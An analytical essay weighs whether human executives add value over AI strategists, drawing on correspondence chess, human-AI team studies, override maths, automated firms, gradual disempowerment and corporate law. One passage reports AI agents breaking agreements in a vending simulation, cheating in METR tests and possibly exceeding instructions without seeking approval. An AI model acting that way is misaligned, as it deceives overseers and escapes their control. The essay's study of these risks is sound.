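Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. For years, the best players could still beat opponents who had engines too. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that led to an endgame with an extra pawn, but the defender could set up a blockade that made the pawn worthless. Edwards found another move that led to an endgame he could win, although the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

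Engines based on neural networks then closed most of this gap within about two years. Edwards won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with locked pawns. He tried such a plan in the championship final, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He chose another route, and the game still ended in a draw.

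Edwards's account gives Barak and Edelman some support, because long-range planning was one of the last things people could do better than chess engines. But people lost that edge as engines improved, without anyone having to solve the problem of learning from results that take ten years to arrive.

The 33rd final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion A.S. Dronov, according to the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025). Ten players shared the title. In the 34th final, 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, and all were draws (Tani, 2026, the next year's report). The unfinished games may include the most hard-fought ones, so somebody could still win. But *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws.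 Nickel was helping to organise a trial of a scoring system that gives more credit for some draws than for others.

Whatever people add to these teams almost never wins a game, but the draws don't prove that they add nothing. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a person who improved on a nearly perfect engine would have no way to show it. Business has no such limit, because a company with a good plan can usually find a better one. A small human contribution could therefore keep its value longer in business strategy than it did in chess.

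### Combinations in other fields

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of human and AI teams. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which provide 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

On average, the combination did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone, and when the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Combinations did worse than the better of the two on tasks where they chose among fixed options. They did slightly better on tasks where they created something, such as a text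 or an image, but there were too few of those results to rule out chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations made no significant difference.

In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, where the AI was equally accurate at both. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews and made the AI's results worse, but they were good at identifying birds and made its results better.

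*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the review's experiments predate today's models and mostly tested simple classifiers, which is an important limitation for this question. The paper cites a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors worked on diagnoses with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it, while GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, so the doctors who had it evidently made little use of its advice.

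In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a rule to choose between a human answer and GPT-5-mini's, based on how confident each was, instead of leaving the final decision to people. This raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so confidence didn't reliably show when to use the human answer.

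| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | What made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | A person |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | A person |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 92% | 76% | A person |
| Mixed questions with GPT-5-mini | 50% | 69% | 69% | A rule based on confidence |

A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found more potential to improve accuracy by combining human and AI judgments, but no reliable way to do it. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. A majority vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so always choosing the correct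 answer when either had it would have reached 78%. But across 260 ways of setting up the choice, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than relying only on whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

These questions probably overstate how much people can add, because Shi and colleagues left out tasks on which AI was nearly always right. The participants were also online workers, not experts. Still, people's errors overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other, so a person may be a more useful check on an AI than a second AI. Anthropic's office shop offers some support for this, since the agent acting as chief executive shared the shopkeeper agent's blind spots.

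Some human-AI teams do succeed. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing a recommendation from a language model, which had been given the recommendation of a standard ordering formula. These people scored about 10% higher than either the model or people working with the formula alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either kind because people and AI made different errors. Pooling many opinions avoids relying on one doctor to know when the AI is wrong. A company could also pool forecasts from directors and AI systems, but no single person would be making the decision.

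### When an override helps

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of decisions, and a person overrides it in 20% of them. In the other 80%, the result is whatever the AI would have chosen. The team's accuracy is therefore

80% + 20%·(h − a),

where h is how often the person is right in the overridden cases and a is how often the AI would have been right in them. The team beats the AI only if h is greater than a. Nothing else about the person's ability matters.

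The table shows two executives who each make 100 decisions between two options, so that one is right whenever the other is wrong.

| | Accuracy deciding alone | Right in the 20 overrides | AI right in those 20 | AI right in the other 80 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | 60% | 14 | 6 | 74 | 88% |
| Executive B | 82% | 8 | 12 | 68 | 76% |

A board that chose between Executives A and B by their overall records would choose the wrong one. A is much worse than the AI overall but overrides it in the right cases. B is slightly better than the AI overall but makes the team worse, because B overrides the AI in the wrong cases and defers to it in others where B would have been right.

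When decisions differ in size, the company should measure the money gained or lost instead of counting correct answers. An executive who wrongly blocks nine small projects may still leave the company better off if the tenth veto prevents a ruinous merger. But a veto can also block the one project that would have made the company rich, and that loss is much harder to see afterwards.

An executive may override the AI because they know something it doesn't, or because they disagree with it about the same facts. Disagreement alone helps only if the executive knows what kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, as some centaur chess players knew their engines' weaknesses. Private information can help even an executive whose judgment is generally worse than the AI's, but it has to be strong evidence. An AI that is right 80% of the time is right four times for every time it is wrong, so to justify reversing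 its choice between two options with equal stakes, the executive needs evidence that is more than four times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time recommends buying a company, and the chief executive hears privately that the target's chief engineer plans to leave. If this happens in 30% of bad acquisitions and 10% of good ones, the news is three times as likely when the AI is wrong, but the recommendation still has a 57% chance of being right. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the news would have to be more than 19 times as likely when the AI is wrong to justify overriding it. So the same private knowledge justifies fewer overrides as AI improves.

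Managers often overestimate what they know. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier summary of the paper reports that the test was introduced at different times across 131 locations and that people hired with it stayed about 15% longer. Given similar applicants, managers who more often overruled the test made worse hires on average. They may well have noticed things the test missed, but if so, bias or mistakes outweighed the benefit.

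This evidence is useful because it comes from real companies, but it mainly measures how long workers stayed. A manager might accept a shorter stay in exchange for someone who was better with customers. The study also compares managers who often overruled the test with those who rarely did, so some individual overrides could have been excellent.

Seeing the AI's answer can also weaken a person's ability to correct it. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When a Sonnet model showed them three possible answers with reasons, this fell to 20.6%, even though the answers were in random order. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a chief executive should write down a view before reading the AI's. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI learned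 to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of gains among the more experienced recruiters. As AI advisers get better, people may find it harder to stay alert enough to catch the remaining mistakes.

### What carries over to strategy

The closest test to a strategic decision gives little evidence that people add value. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people, including 346 managers and three investors with business degrees, to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were still raising money, so nobody could know the answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best human forecaster. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone.

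With only 30 projects and several models to choose from, the winner's score probably includes some luck. The results also arrived soon after the predictions, and a project can raise a lot of money and still fail as a business. Most importantly, Csaszar and colleagues gave people and models the same information, which makes the comparison fair but excludes private knowledge, the main thing an executive might add. An investor who had worked with one of the founders, for example, could have known something that no model saw.

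In chess, the player and the engine can both see the whole board. A company's chief executive may know things the AI doesn't, such as that an important customer is unhappy or that two senior managers can't work together. Giving the AI better access to records would remove some of this advantage. The chief executive can also tell the AI about a complaint the customer made only over dinner, and the AI can weigh it against everything else. In that case the chief executive is useful as a source of information, but the company may not need them to make the final decision.

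Better records wouldn't capture what people say only to someone they trust, or impressions that an executive can't put into words, such as a sense that the other side in a negotiation is bluffing. Overrides based on this kind of information are the most likely to remain helpful, but even that is uncertain, because the hiring managers also had impressions of the candidates.

The rules of business also change more than those of chess, however good a company's records are. Records of how customers behaved before a new technology arrived may be a poor guide to what happens next. But changing rules make judgment harder for people as well as for AI.

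Slow feedback creates another problem for the human-led firm. A chess player learns from each finished game whether overruling the engine was a good idea. Suppose a chief executive overrules an AI adviser five times a year and is right 60% of the time. As with the executives' own decisions, it would take about 150 overrides, or 30 years, to distinguish this record from a coin toss. The company would have replaced the AI many times by then, so the executive's sense of where it goes wrong would also be out of date. A board may therefore never find out whether its chief executive improves on the AI's advice, and an executive who makes decisions worse could stay in charge for a long time.

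Everyone agrees that the aim of chess is to win, but a company's owners have to choose its aims, and that choice isn't always a matter of accuracy. A family that owns a company may prefer to keep a factory open in its home town even if closing it would raise profits. If an AI recommends closing the factory and the family refuses, the family is telling the AI what to aim for, not correcting a mistake or making one. Reading the family's letters might help an AI predict its answer, but the decision would still belong to the family. If the owners simply want the company to be worth as much as possible in ten years, however, then either pursuing market share or taking quick profits will serve that aim better, and an AI could turn out to be better at choosing between them.

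## A human-led firm against a fully automated one

Barak and Edelman's two firms both have AI engineers, so AI's engineering skill gives neither an advantage. They differ in who sets the strategy. The automated firm's clearest advantage is speed, because its AI staff never have to wait for a person to decide. That could make it six times as fast as its rival if nothing else slows it down, but only about 10% faster if waiting for customers used to take half its time.

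A human-led firm that is only slightly slower than a fully automated one might survive. But the person in charge might still only sign what the AI proposes. Whether they do more depends on competition, what the owners want and, to a small extent, the law.

### What an automated firm could copy

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the case for automation in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work. He also assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and Barak and Edelman dispute much of that assumption. The essay is therefore more useful for working out what would follow from a good AI chief executive than for judging whether anyone will build one.

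Patel notes that anyone with the software for one excellent AI manager can run as many copies as they can pay for. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products, so he relies on summaries, dashboards and, by Patel's count, 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI chief executive could do all those managers' jobs, write the strategy for every product and check every change to the code. They could then pass what they learned to a central model, which would hold far more information about the company than any person could.

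An automated firm with a good way of working could also start a hundred copies of itself in different industries, so good strategies would spread faster than they do now. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who says exceptional companies today can't clone themselves and take over every market because nobody can copy their people.

Patel thinks Google could find it worth spending $100 billion a year to run its AI chief executive, because the money would buy millions of hours of planning and simulations of many five-year strategies. This is the least convincing part of his case. If nobody knows how a rival will respond to a takeover, the thousandth simulation may add little to the tenth, since all of them rely on the same guesses. Patel partly accepts this, writing that a firm's internal planning needs the slower, outside check of profits and losses.

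A human-led firm could have many of the same benefits. It can copy its best AI engineer, let its AI staff pool what they learn, and buy the same simulations from an AI adviser, but it can't copy its human chief executive. The automated firm's distinctive advantages are that its chief executive can attend to everything at once and that no project waits for approval.

Large companies already save executives' time by sending up only the problems that nobody lower down can solve. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." A human-led firm could similarly leave routine decisions to AI, but this makes sense only if the person at the top handles the exceptions better than the AI would.

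Chatterji and colleagues also describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which workers pass hard problems to whoever knows more. Total output is higher when AI can pursue projects by itself than when it can only assist people. This suggests that keeping AI in an advisory role reduces output. However, in the model, anyone who knows enough will solve the problem, whereas a chief executive can know a great deal about an industry and still choose the wrong strategy.

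### What a person at the top could add

People know many things they can't put into words. Chatterji and colleagues retell the story of engineers at Matsushita, a Japanese electronics company, who in 1985 could not get a bread-making machine to bake evenly. X-rays of the dough didn't help. A software developer named Ikuko Tanaka then spent months as an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and noticed that the baker stretched and twisted the dough in a distinctive way. The engineers built that motion into the machine.

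An AI model also has knowledge that it can't explain, but its developers can copy the model, along with that knowledge, to another machine. Human knowledge of this kind stays scattered among individuals, so a company needs to employ people like Tanaka to use it. A firm with an AI chief executive could employ them too. A human chief executive has a stronger advantage in relationships. A supplier may accept an informal promise from someone whose reputation would suffer if they broke it, but ask an AI for a contract and a deposit.

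Investors may also prefer a human-led firm. In Patel's automated firm, the managers are copies with the same aims, so they don't work against each other as human managers sometimes do. But he expects a worse conflict between AI executives, who know everything about the company, and shareholders, who know roughly nothing. Shareholders who can't check what the executives are doing will want a higher return for the risk. Suppose a company is expected to earn £100 million a year indefinitely. If investors require a return of 8%, they will pay £1.25 billion for it. If they require 10% because an AI runs it, they will pay £1 billion. The automated firm would have to earn 25% more to be worth as much as the human-led one.

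Such distrust can be self-fulfilling. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. An automated firm that made good decisions could fail in a similar way if its lenders panicked. But a few years of good results might remove the distrust.

Copying also spreads mistakes. Suppose a bank has 100 branch managers, each with a 5% chance of badly misjudging the property market, and the bank fails if more than 20 of them do. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance of failure is less than one in ten million. If all 100 are copies of one AI with the same evidence, they are all right or all wrong together, so the chance of failure is 5%, even though the average number of mistakes is five in both cases.

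Real managers don't err independently, since they read the same news and follow the same fashions. A human-led firm would also have AI branch managers, so it would be safer only if its chief executive noticed the mistake they all shared. The executive might, because Shi and colleagues found that people's errors overlap less with a model's errors than another model's do. An automated firm could get part of this protection by using models from several developers.

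An AI chief executive might also exceed its instructions. Agents have already broken agreements in a vending simulation and cheated in METR's tests. In a real company, a human executive who has to approve every large payment could stop some of this behaviour. But approval helps only if the agent asks for it, and an agent that ignores other rules may not ask. A bank that refuses to release large sums without a second signature gives better protection, and the owners of an automated firm could arrange that without a person choosing the strategy.

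These arguments support having people somewhere in the firm or controls on what its AI can do, but only some support having a person decide the firm's direction.

### How much speed is worth

Suppose a company takes 200 days to develop a product, launch it and decide what to do next. People spend 10 of those days, or 5%, making decisions. AI then learns to do everything else 100 times faster, so the other 190 days shrink to 1.9. The human-led firm still needs 10 days for decisions and completes the cycle in 11.9 days, about 17 times faster than before. In the automated firm, AI makes the decisions 100 times faster too, so the whole cycle takes 2 days.

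The automated firm therefore completes about six cycles for each one its human-led rival does. To keep pace, the human-led firm has to gain about six times as much from each cycle. A chief executive who made every product twice as profitable would still leave the firm far behind.

Now suppose that 100 of the original 200 days were spent waiting for customers to try the product and decide whether to buy it again. AI can't shorten that wait. The human-led firm needs 100 days of waiting, 10 days of decisions and 0.9 days of other work, or 110.9 days in all. The automated firm needs 101. The speed-up is only 1.80 for the human-led firm and 1.98 for the automated one, so the human-led firm can keep pace by gaining about 10% more per cycle.

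More generally, let w be the share of the original cycle that goes on waiting, d the share that goes on decisions, and k the number of times faster AI works than people. The human-led firm's gain per cycle then has to be

[w + d + (1 − w − d)/k] / [w + (1 − w)/k]

times its rival's. The table keeps decisions at 5% and AI's speed at 100 times a person's.

| Share of the original cycle spent waiting | Speed-up of the human-led firm | Speed-up of the automated firm | Gain per cycle the human-led firm needs, compared with its rival |
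|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 times | 100 times | 5.95 times |
| 10% | 6.3 times | 9.2 times | 1.45 times |
| 50% | 1.80 times | 1.98 times | 1.10 times |
| 90% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.05 times |

Even a little unavoidable waiting removes most of the automated firm's advantage, and faster AI doesn't restore it. If AI worked 1,000 times as fast as people, the human-led firm would need to gain 51 times as much per cycle to keep up when there was no waiting, but still only 10% more when waiting took half the original cycle.

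The human-led firm can also change how it makes decisions. In the example without waiting, its people could keep only the most important tenth of the decision-making and leave the rest to AI. The cycle would then take about three days instead of 11.9, and the firm would need to gain only 1.5 times as much as its rival. When the firm has to wait for results, executives can use that time to make any decisions that don't depend on them, so those decisions add no time to the cycle.

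The calculation is less favourable to people when a firm can run many projects at once. A company can launch one product while it waits to see how customers respond to another, but its chief executive has only so many working days. If each product takes 10 days of decisions, one person working every day could handle about 36 products a year. An automated firm could handle 1,000 with enough computing power. The chief executive of a company that makes phone games might therefore be a serious bottleneck, even though players take months to lose interest. This problem wouldn't arise at a company deciding whether to build a single nuclear power station, because it has no other projects to run in parallel.

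The answer therefore depends on where the delays lie. Chatterji and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who lists things that could limit the value of greater intelligence, including the speed of the outside world, the need for data and the laws of physics. These limits matter a great deal to a drug company waiting for trial results but very little to a firm that trades shares.

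Some delays will also shrink. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents may shop on people's behalf and would never tire of looking for bargains. If such agents could respond to a price cut within seconds, a shop would no longer have to wait weeks to see its effect. Its owners would then lose more by requiring a person to approve every price. The owners would still have to wait to learn whether people liked what the agents bought.

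### What comparative advantage doesn't promise

If people had a comparative advantage in strategy, a firm short of computing power would have a reason to leave strategy to them. That advantage alone would not determine how well the firm paid them or how much control they had.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. For example, if $10,000 of computing could replace a year of a strategist's work, no firm would pay the strategist much more than that, whatever they used to earn. If computing power became scarcer and its price doubled, the strategist's wage could double too. People's comparative advantage would come from the shortage of computing power, which might not last.

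In the same model, the share of national income that goes to workers falls towards zero as computing power grows. This can happen without wages falling. If total wages stayed at $60 while national income grew from $100 to $10,000, workers' share would drop from 60% to 0.6%. Workers would be no poorer, but nearly all the new income, and the influence that comes with investing it, would go to the owners of the computers.

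Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. In his model, AI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that computers may never take over many of today's jobs, because growth doesn't depend on them. Strategy is probably bottleneck work, since a company's growth depends on choosing what to do next, so chief executives might lose their jobs while waiters and tour guides keep theirs. But the model assumes that AI can do everything, so it can't be used to predict whether AI will become good at strategy.

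The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh made that question central in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can keep rising if there are always tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse once machines can do everything people can. A lasting human advantage in strategy could therefore matter to wages as well as to companies, provided that the advantage was in doing the work and that enough people could do it, not just a few hundred chief executives.

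Economists who study "weak links" give a reason to expect human work to matter for a long time. A weak link is a task that limits the whole result, however well the other tasks go. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The speed calculation shows the same effect, since making 95% of the work 100 times faster made the human-led firm only 17 times faster.

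In an extreme case, a firm's output is only as good as its weakest task. Suppose AI does the engineering at a quality of 100 and a person sets the strategy at a quality of 10, so the firm's output is 10. An AI strategist with a quality of 11 would raise output by only 10%, even though AI engineers might be far better than human ones. So if Barak and Edelman are right that people and AI will be close to equal at strategy, automating it gains the firm little. But if an AI strategist reached 50, the firm's output would be five times as high. Improving the weakest task also raises output most, so AI developers have a strong reason to work on strategy once they have automated the rest.

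How long that takes is disputed. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has historically grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a person's doubles about every 23 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their paper for forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. It contrasts these forecasts with the large effects that AI researchers and company heads expect within decades or even years, and attributes most of the difference to weak links.

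Past automation may be a poor guide. Earlier machines usually did one kind of work, so inventors had to remove weak links one at a time. A general AI that could learn most of the remaining tasks would remove many at once. Strategy could still be among the last tasks to be automated, because its feedback is slow, but the period when it was the only human task left might be short.

### Would competition push people out?

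Even if human strategists were good enough, their companies might lose to rivals that had none. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broad version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). As Jedlička summarises it, people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI becomes more capable than human experts, without any AI seizing power. In the economy, they would first lose their jobs and then their role in decisions. Each company would have a reason to hand more decisions to AI, because those that didn't would fall behind.

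*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows how companies might do this even if they foresaw the harm. Suppose ten companies can each save $10 million by replacing their workers with AI. When one company does so, its former workers spend less, which reduces profits by $2 million at each of the ten companies, or $20 million in total. The company that automates still comes out $8 million ahead, so all ten automate. Each then saves $10 million but loses $20 million. In one illustrative case in the paper, firms in competitive markets automate at twice the rate that would be best for them jointly.

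Replacing one chief executive has hardly any effect on customers' spending, so this model doesn't apply directly to strategy. But the loss of human control could create a similar problem. A company with a faster AI chief executive keeps all the extra profit, while everyone shares the harm if people can no longer correct what AI-run companies do.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that none of this requires people to give up ownership. He writes that he could compete by letting his AIs make him as much money as possible without oversight. If the AIs were aligned, meaning they did what their owners wanted, the profits would still go to people. He thinks a small number of owners and officials would probably gain great power, rather than everyone losing it.

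This is a good answer about wealth, but it leaves no role for human strategic judgment, because in Davidson's example the AI alone sets the strategy. He doesn't regard that as a loss, because he thinks aligned AI could make better decisions than people, whom he calls selfish, close-minded and incompetent. If he is right, an owner who cares only about results has no reason to keep a human chief executive.

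Kulveit answers in *Also very rough response* that formal power may stop bringing real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Similarly, the AI systems in a large institution might serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge approve whatever the systems propose. Another commenter objects that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. On this view, people would notice they were losing control and fight over it.

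A company's owners may not notice so easily. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that managers already know far more than investors about what happens inside a company, and AI managers would widen the gap. The essay also compares human owners to the landowning aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost its dominance as new industries grew. If 1% of the wealth went to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share would halve after 69 rounds, or after seven if 10% did.

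The essay assumes that some AI systems would accumulate their own wealth. Davidson doubts that competition would lead to this, and he expects people to use AI to invest in new industries as successfully as AI systems would. His view is more convincing as long as AI systems can't own property. The warning about managers is harder to answer, because owners can become richer while understanding less of what their companies do.

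Jedlička objects to the forecasting method itself, because scenarios such as Kulveit's include feedback that strengthens the trend but leave out feedback that would weaken it, such as organised resistance. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through. Customers might boycott automated firms, and governments might restrict them. But this resistance has to be widespread to work, because if one country allowed automated firms and they did well, companies elsewhere would be under pressure to copy them.

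The competitive pressure to replace a human chief executive depends on how much a firm loses by keeping one. The salary is trivial, since $10 million a year adds only 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion. Mistakes and delays could cost much more. If an automated firm and a human-led one started at the same size, the automated firm would take 70 years to become twice as large as the other if it grew 1% a year faster, but less than four if it grew 20% a year faster. Owners who want a person to choose the strategy could therefore keep one for decades in an industry where customers or regulators cause most of the delay, but perhaps not for long in one where AI can do almost everything immediately.

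### Does the law require a human strategist?

Some company laws already rule out a board made up only of AI systems. In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, every director of a corporation must be a natural person, meaning a human being. German law requires the same of everyone on a stock corporation's management board. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one human director.

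These rules require a human signature, but the person who signs doesn't have to have thought of the strategy. Delaware allows a board to let others run a company under its direction. The directors could ask an AI for a plan every month and approve it every time. The company would then be formally led by humans even though an AI was choosing its strategy.

Directors do have duties beyond signing. British directors must exercise independent judgment, so they may take advice but may not simply obey it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for agreeing to sell the company after a meeting of about two hours, without properly informing themselves about its value. But the next year Delaware began allowing companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness. A director who approves an AI's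 plans without much thought may therefore risk little money.

Directors also have limited time. Suppose a board can spend 250 hours a year on the company's decisions, and its AI makes 10,000 significant ones. If the directors reviewed all of them, they would have a minute and a half for each. If they reviewed only the ten most important, they would have 25 hours each, enough to question the AI's assumptions and consult people outside the company.

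*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a different arrangement, the "A-corp", a company that people own but AI runs, including setting its strategy. It considers the objection that such companies would hasten the disempowerment of humanity, and replies in part that the remedies will have to be political. An owner would have little reason to let the AI spend the company's money on its own goals, but if the company did well, the owner might let it use some of the assets as it liked, as a "salary".

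A law meant to preserve human judgment would have to name the decisions that people must make and give people enough time to make them. It would slow companies least if it started with mergers and other commitments that are hard to reverse. If a company has to wait five years to learn whether a merger was wise, ten days of human deliberation add about half a percent to that wait.

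## Tests that could show the view to be wrong

A law requiring a person to sign a company's strategy would not make that person's judgment valuable. Testing whether it is valuable means comparing the results of people and AI agents, and most comparisons so far have ended within weeks or months. Longer comparisons are possible, but they will settle little unless both sides of the debate agree beforehand which kind of human advantage they are testing and what would count as evidence against it.

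### What would count against each version

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute edge | AI beats skilled people on decisions scored years later | People beat AI on those decisions |
| Near parity | AI's lead on those decisions is large enough for human-led firms to fall far behind | AI's lead shrinks towards zero as the range lengthens |
| Added value | Human overrides of AI's strategic recommendations stop improving results | Overrides go on improving results after the company adopts newer models |
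| Comparative advantage | Firms with cheap computing power no longer gain by assigning people to strategy | Those firms still gain more from people's hours in strategy than in other work |

Testing the claim of near parity requires a numerical threshold. Barak and Edelman say that AI with long-term goals would have to put organisations without it at a "severe competitive disadvantage", but they don't say how large a disadvantage counts as severe. A gap of five percentage points in annual return seems a reasonable threshold. If two firms start at the same size and reinvest their returns, one that earns 15% a year will be about 56% larger after a decade than one that earns 10%.

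A fair test also has to account for newer models. If people beat a 2026 model on decisions scored in 2031, critics can reply that a 2031 model would have won. Organisers could start a new round every year with the best model available and compare results over the same time span. If people's lead on decisions scored after three years shrinks from round to round, it is probably temporary. If it holds through five or six generations of models while AI improves at everything else, that would be strong evidence of a lasting edge. A win for AI would need less repetition, because if one model beats people on long-range decisions, its successors probably will too.

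### Forecasts scored by distance

The easiest test to run asks people and AI the same questions at several distances into the future. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built much of what this requires in *ForecastBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions whose answers are not yet known. They put 200 of these questions to expert forecasters, the general public and language models. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the questions based on data series ask for forecasts from 7 days to ten years ahead. A three-year forecast made in 2024 can be checked in 2027, and a ten-year one in 2034.

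So far there is little evidence on long-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that the questions resolved at the time were mostly short-range and rich in data. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, which would allow current models to be compared with up-to-date human forecasts.

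The long-range questions are mostly about whether a figure will rise or fall, which is very different from choosing a market to enter. Csaszar and colleagues used a better format in their crowdfunding contest, where the models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons in all. Researchers could do the same with 30 newly announced mergers, asking which merger in each pair will have earned back more of its price by 2031.

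The result can depend on how forecasts are scored, because everyone's accuracy falls towards that of a simple rule as the range grows. Suppose the rule's average error is 0.25 at every range. One month ahead, people's error is 0.10 and AI's is 0.08. Five years ahead, the errors are 0.24 and 0.23. The difference in error has halved, as Barak and Edelman would expect. But AI's improvement on the rule is 13% larger than people's at one month and twice as large at five years, so by that measure its lead has grown. The organisers should choose their measure in advance. The difference in error is probably closer to what better forecasts would earn a company. Only a lower error for people than for AI at five years would show that people have an absolute advantage.

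One existing comparison goes against the expected pattern, though only over very short horizons. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted the accuracy of language models and prediction markets against the time left before each event. Some models beat the market when more time was left, while the market was more accurate close to the event because traders reacted faster to news. Reacting faster to news doesn't show who can better forecast events in 2031, so this is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman.

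The main drawback of these tests is the wait for results. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, a model has probably memorised events from before its training data ended, so a fair test has to use events that haven't happened yet. A developer could avoid the wait by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could provide human forecasts for comparison. It scored forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally good. A modern model trained on nothing written after mid-2022 could answer the same questions now. This would allow an immediate comparison of forecasts looking up to three years ahead, though the model would be expensive to build and 38 questions is a small sample.

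Barak and Edelman also suggest research that would test their reasoning more directly, by studying how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning and whether they reduce complex models' lead over simple ones. Researchers could increase the randomness in a simulated market and see whether a large model loses its advantage over a small one. If it didn't, the argument from unpredictability would be weaker, although a simulation can't show how noisy real markets are.

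### Letting a coin decide who has the last word

To test whether an executive's judgment adds value to an AI's, a company could have the AI recommend a course of action and the executive write down whether they would follow it. After that, a computer would choose at random whether the company follows the AI or the executive. When the two agree, the random choice makes no difference, so the company learns about overrides only from the cases where they disagree.

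Researchers can run a much smaller trial if they record which of the AI's choices the executive disputes. Suppose the AI's choices turn out well 80% of the time and the executive disputes a fifth of them. In the disputed cases, the executive's choice turns out well 60% of the time and the AI's 40%, so human approval raises the overall success rate from 80% to 84%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a trial that compared all decisions would need about 2,900 of them, while one that compared only the disputed cases would need about 190 disputes, or about 940 decisions in total. No chief executive makes 940 strategic decisions, but a group of retail chains choosing sites for new shops could collect that many in a few years.

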